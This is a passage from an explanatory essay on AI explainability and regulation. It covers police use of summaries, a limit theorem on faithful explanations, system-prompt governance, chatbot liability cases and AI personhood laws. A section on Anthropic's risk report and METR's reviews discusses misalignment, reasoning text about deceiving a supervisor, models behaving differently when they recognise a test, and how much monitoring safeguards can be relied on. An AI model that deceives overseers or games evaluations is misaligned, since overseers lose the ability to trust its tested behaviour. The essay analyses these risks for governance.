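The objection goes too far, because checking is often quicker than writing. An officer can look up whether a witness said the car was blue much faster than they could summarise the whole interview. The objection is much stronger when the summary leaves something out. Somebody has to read the interview to discover that a sentence about a threat is missing. In the experiment with altered explanations, people noticed missing steps far less often than contradictions.

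Relins and Birks also question rules that require extra care only for "high-stakes" uses. A summary of an incident may seem like routine paperwork, but a supervisor may later rely on it to decide whether a child needs protection. The AI Act has the same problem, because it ties its strictest duties to particular uses and the same text can be used in several ways.

They recommend that police forces prefer single-purpose tools where practical, and pause operational use of language models until researchers have suitable tests and findings for specific policing tasks. Better explanations alone would not end the pause. A force could meet part of the standard by comparing several hundred summaries with the original interviews and counting the important omissions, even if nobody could explain how the model wrote the summaries.

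### A proof about complete explanations

Better technology can't remove every limit on explanation. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved that an AI system and its explanation can't satisfy all four of these conditions:

1. The system works in a complex environment, where correct outputs are hard to derive from the inputs.
2. It performs well.
3. People can interpret the explanation.
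4. The explanation is completely faithful to the system's behaviour.

"Completely faithful" has a strict meaning here. Using the explanation, a program fixed in advance must be able to calculate the probability of every possible output, as precisely as anyone likes. Suzuki and Wang don't define interpretability directly. They rely on the fact that an explanation has to be reasonably short for a person to read and remember it, and prove that

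−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Here x is the input, y is an output, and Q(y|x) is the probability the system gives that output. The explanation e has |e| characters, each taking up to L bits. C(y|x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of y given x, which is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the system or the question.

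The inequality holds because a completely faithful explanation lets a computer recover the system's probabilities. If the system gives the right output a high probability, the computer needs only a little more information to identify that output. The explanation and the extra information together form a program for producing the output, so they can't be much shorter than the shortest such program.

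Suppose the shortest program that produces a good answer is 20,000 bits long, and that, given the system's probability for that answer, 2,000 more bits are needed to specify it. If we ignore the constant and the logarithm of the explanation's length, the explanation needs at least 18,000 bits. At seven bits per character, that is about 2,600 characters, or roughly a page.

The theorem is limited because a page is short enough to read, and its inequality never requires the explanation of one short reply to be very long. A program can always just print the reply, so C(y|x) can't greatly exceed the reply's length. For a system that only approves or refuses loans, the inequality allows an extremely short explanation. The exact probability of refusal would count as a completely faithful explanation of the system's behaviour towards an applicant, though it includes no reason for the decision.

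The theorem is more relevant to demands for a complete account of a chatbot's behaviour across all the long, complicated things people ask it to write. Suzuki and Wang conclude that policymakers should assume explanations will always be incomplete. Their conclusion doesn't make Article 86 impossible to obey, since the article requires an explanation of only the main elements of a decision. The proof also doesn't establish how good an incomplete explanation can be, which Suzuki and Wang leave for future work.

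### What regulators can do with a partial explanation

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that researchers should judge explanations of models by the decisions they make possible. For a regulator, a useful method would support an audit or another practical measure, cost less than a blunt step such as pausing deployment, and make sense to non-experts. For example, researchers can alter a medical model's internal activity to test whether its predictions depend on a patient's demographic group. If the predictions do, a regulator could require a correction without knowing everything the model computes.

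One well-tested finding can be enough to prove that a model has a fault. Showing that it has no dangerous mechanism anywhere is much harder, because a clean diagram of one calculation can't show that the rest of the model is safe. Orgad and colleagues call this problem "largely unsolved", even when outsiders can examine a model's weights.

Regulators can also do a lot without explaining how a system works. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) compares AI with medicines, which regulators have approved on the basis of trials and later monitoring without fully knowing how they work. A regulator could give the bank's system thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in postcode and compare the results. This could reveal discrimination that no single explanation would, but it wouldn't tell an applicant why the bank refused them, so it can't replace Article 86. Tran also warns that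 rules for audits and certification determine who must disclose what, and to whom. An auditor who sees only what a company chooses to share may know little more than the public.

### Governing a model through its instructions

Many chatbots receive written instructions, called a system prompt, that users don't see. The software adds them to the model's input before the user's request. A system prompt might include an instruction to be polite, or never to write about real public figures.

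System prompts are attractive to regulate because officials can read them without technical training. But regulators who inspect the prompts instead of testing the model assume that it follows written rules much as a conscientious employee would. The opposing view is that a system prompt is additional input text that changes the probabilities of different replies, and that only testing can show by how much.

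*Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) examines how the US and the EU treat system prompts. A US executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A company may disclose its system prompt as evidence of neutrality. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published the same month, evaluators of the most advanced models receive a specification that includes the system prompt.

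The European approach is better in one respect, because it gives the prompt to people who will also test the model. The American guidance of December 2025 covers tests for bias in a model's output but includes no method for checking whether a system prompt has the intended effect. The EU code, however, doesn't require companies to record changes to the prompt or re-evaluate the model after a change, though a company can rewrite a prompt in minutes.

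Neumann and colleagues also reviewed 287 research papers, whose claims about such instructions often conflicted. In some studies, explicit instructions reduced unsafe replies. In others, models stopped following instructions in long conversations, or followed low-priority instructions more reliably than high-priority ones. Neumann and colleagues warn of a "false sense of control" and a "compliance illusion", in which a prompt appears to meet a rule but the model's behavior does not.

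Suppose the system prompt in the detective story says "Never name the murderer", and this cuts the probability that the model names anyone in any one conversation to 2%. The instruction works well, but there is still an 87% chance that the model will break it at least once in 100 independent conversations. An inspector can't learn this by reading the instruction. A chart of next-word probabilities with and without the instruction would show its effect at one point in one story, but only repeated tests would show how the model behaves across many conversations.

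A prompt is also only one influence on a model's output. The model's developer, the business that built a product with it and the user may each add instructions, often without seeing the others'. Training also affects the output. Some of DeepSeek's political censorship, for example, is in the model's weights, so a neutral system prompt would not reveal it.

Disclosure is still worthwhile because a prompt is good evidence of what its author wanted. If a company instructs its model to favour one political party, the public has reason to care even if the model follows the instruction only half the time. But a neutral prompt is weak evidence that the model's answers will be neutral.

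The review counted claims instead of measuring how well current models follow instructions, and its search ended in 2025. Newer models may follow instructions better, but regulators would also need tests to find that out. Neumann and colleagues sensibly recommend that companies pair their prompts with evidence of behaviour and keep records of every version.

### Severe risk without a theory of the model's mind

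Arguments about catastrophe often depend on whether a model could want to cause one. People who say it is "only autocomplete" conclude that it has no goals and so can't be dangerous. Others point to published reasoning text about deceiving a supervisor and conclude that the model has a hidden aim. Neither the word-by-word output nor a sentence of reasoning text is enough to establish whether a model has such goals.

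A safety assessment can avoid much of this dispute by asking what a model can do, how it behaves in tests and what would stop it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, takes this approach. According to the forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report runs to 186 pages and covers catastrophic risks from misalignment, from the automation of research and development, and from chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment means that a model acts in ways its developers did not intend. Anthropic's case that this risk is low has several parts:

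| Basis of the argument | What Anthropic claims |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities" |
| Known behaviour | Expected harm from the misalignment it has already found is low |
| Tests and past experience | Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely |
| Safeguards | Measures such as monitoring and isolated test environments would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment |

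Someone who thinks Claude is a mindless machine and someone who thinks it has beliefs could assess each of these claims using the same evidence. Anthropic is less confident in its safeguards in the worst case. It considers them only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had severe, general misalignment that went unnoticed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this case for METR, which evaluates the risks of advanced AI. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the training meant to make the models behave well, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's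 methods would detect a higher risk.

It matters which part of the argument carries the weight. A simplified calculation makes this clear:

P(catastrophe) = P(model is capable) × P(it acts harmfully, if capable) × P(safeguards fail, if it does)

Multiplying invented values of 5% for capability and 10% and 20% for the other two factors gives 0.1%. If the next model is certain to be capable and the other two values stay the same, the result rises twentyfold to 2%. An assessment that depends mainly on limited capabilities can therefore become outdated when the next model arrives, even if nobody learns anything new about its motives.

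A later review suggests this is a practical concern. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

The two reviews also show how much an audit's credibility depends on the auditor's access. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions after making minor changes in response to its comments. For the November review, METR had extensive additional data and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. This gives outsiders more reason to trust the November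 review, though they still have to rely on METR's account of the private data.

Tests of behaviour can also mislead, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, a limitation Anthropic lists in its report. If a model writes "this looks like an evaluation" in its reasoning text before behaving well, researchers have a reason to make the scenario more realistic and run it again. The second test can show whether the behaviour changes, even if the sentence isn't a faithful record of the model's reasoning.

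Anthropic's report also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment. Readers can check any specific criticism in the review against the evidence, but they shouldn't treat it as testimony about Claude's intentions.

### Responsibility for a chatbot's words

The belief that a chatbot is an independent agent can help a company avoid blame. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a passenger had relied on wrong information about bereavement fares from the airline's chatbot, and the airline denied liability. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's position, which it summarised as the claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether the information came from an ordinary page or a chatbot, so it didn't need to know how the chatbot produced its answer.

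The opposite belief came up in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit by a Florida mother whose teenage son died by suicide after long conversations with a companion chatbot. The company argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covered the chatbot's output. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept this argument at that early stage, writing that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". The parties later agreed to settle, so the court never made a final ruling on the question.

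The judge's phrase resembles the next-word account, but that account can't settle whether the law should protect a chatbot's output. The answer could depend on whether a person or company is expressing something through the output, or on the interests of the people who read it, and a chart of probabilities shows neither. A company can also be liable for harm caused by a machine that has no intentions, such as a car with faulty brakes.

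### Laws against AI personhood

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems "nonsentient", or unable to feel anything, and barring them from marrying or owning property.

Legal personhood and the capacity to feel are separate matters. A company is a legal person in many respects, able to own property and be sued, but nobody thinks it feels pain. Utah's law denies personhood to animals as well as AI, though many animals feel pain. A legislator can therefore oppose personhood for AI on practical grounds, such as preventing companies from shifting blame to their software, without taking a position on whether a model could be conscious.

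Ohio's bill takes the position that AI systems have no feelings. No explanatory interface could justify that position, because a reason to distrust what a chatbot says about its feelings doesn't show that it has none. A legislature can decide what legal rights a system has, but passing a bill doesn't determine whether the system has feelings.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch, who worked with Colombatto and Fleming on the study of trust in ChatGPT, warns about this kind of overcorrection in *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto*. He describes two problems that make each other harder to solve. The first is that many users will wrongly attribute human-like consciousness to chatbots that imitate people. The second is that AI might develop real consciousness of a very unfamiliar kind, which current theories are too immature to confirm or rule out. A campaign against the first mistake could persuade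 people that conscious AI is impossible, while taking the second possibility seriously could encourage more users to believe that their chatbot loves them.

In line with Birch's warning, a caption on a teaching tool or chatbot could read, "This chatbot's statements about its feelings are not good evidence that it has any." This corrects the common error without claiming that software cannot have feelings, which is still an open question. The wording is less reassuring than a flat denial, but a company or legislature could use it without having to settle that question.

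### From beliefs to support for regulation

Chen and colleagues' experiments don't show whether people who see a chatbot as a machine want more or fewer rules for it than people who see it as a mind, because the reported outcomes were beliefs, attitudes and reliance, not support for any law. The user studies of word colouring, saliency maps and reasoning text also did not establish how those displays affect support for regulation. The direction of any effect is hard to guess. A person who comes to see a chatbot as a caring friend might want the law to protect it or to keep it away from children. Someone who decides that it only predicts words might see nothing to regulate, or might object to a bank using it to assess loans.
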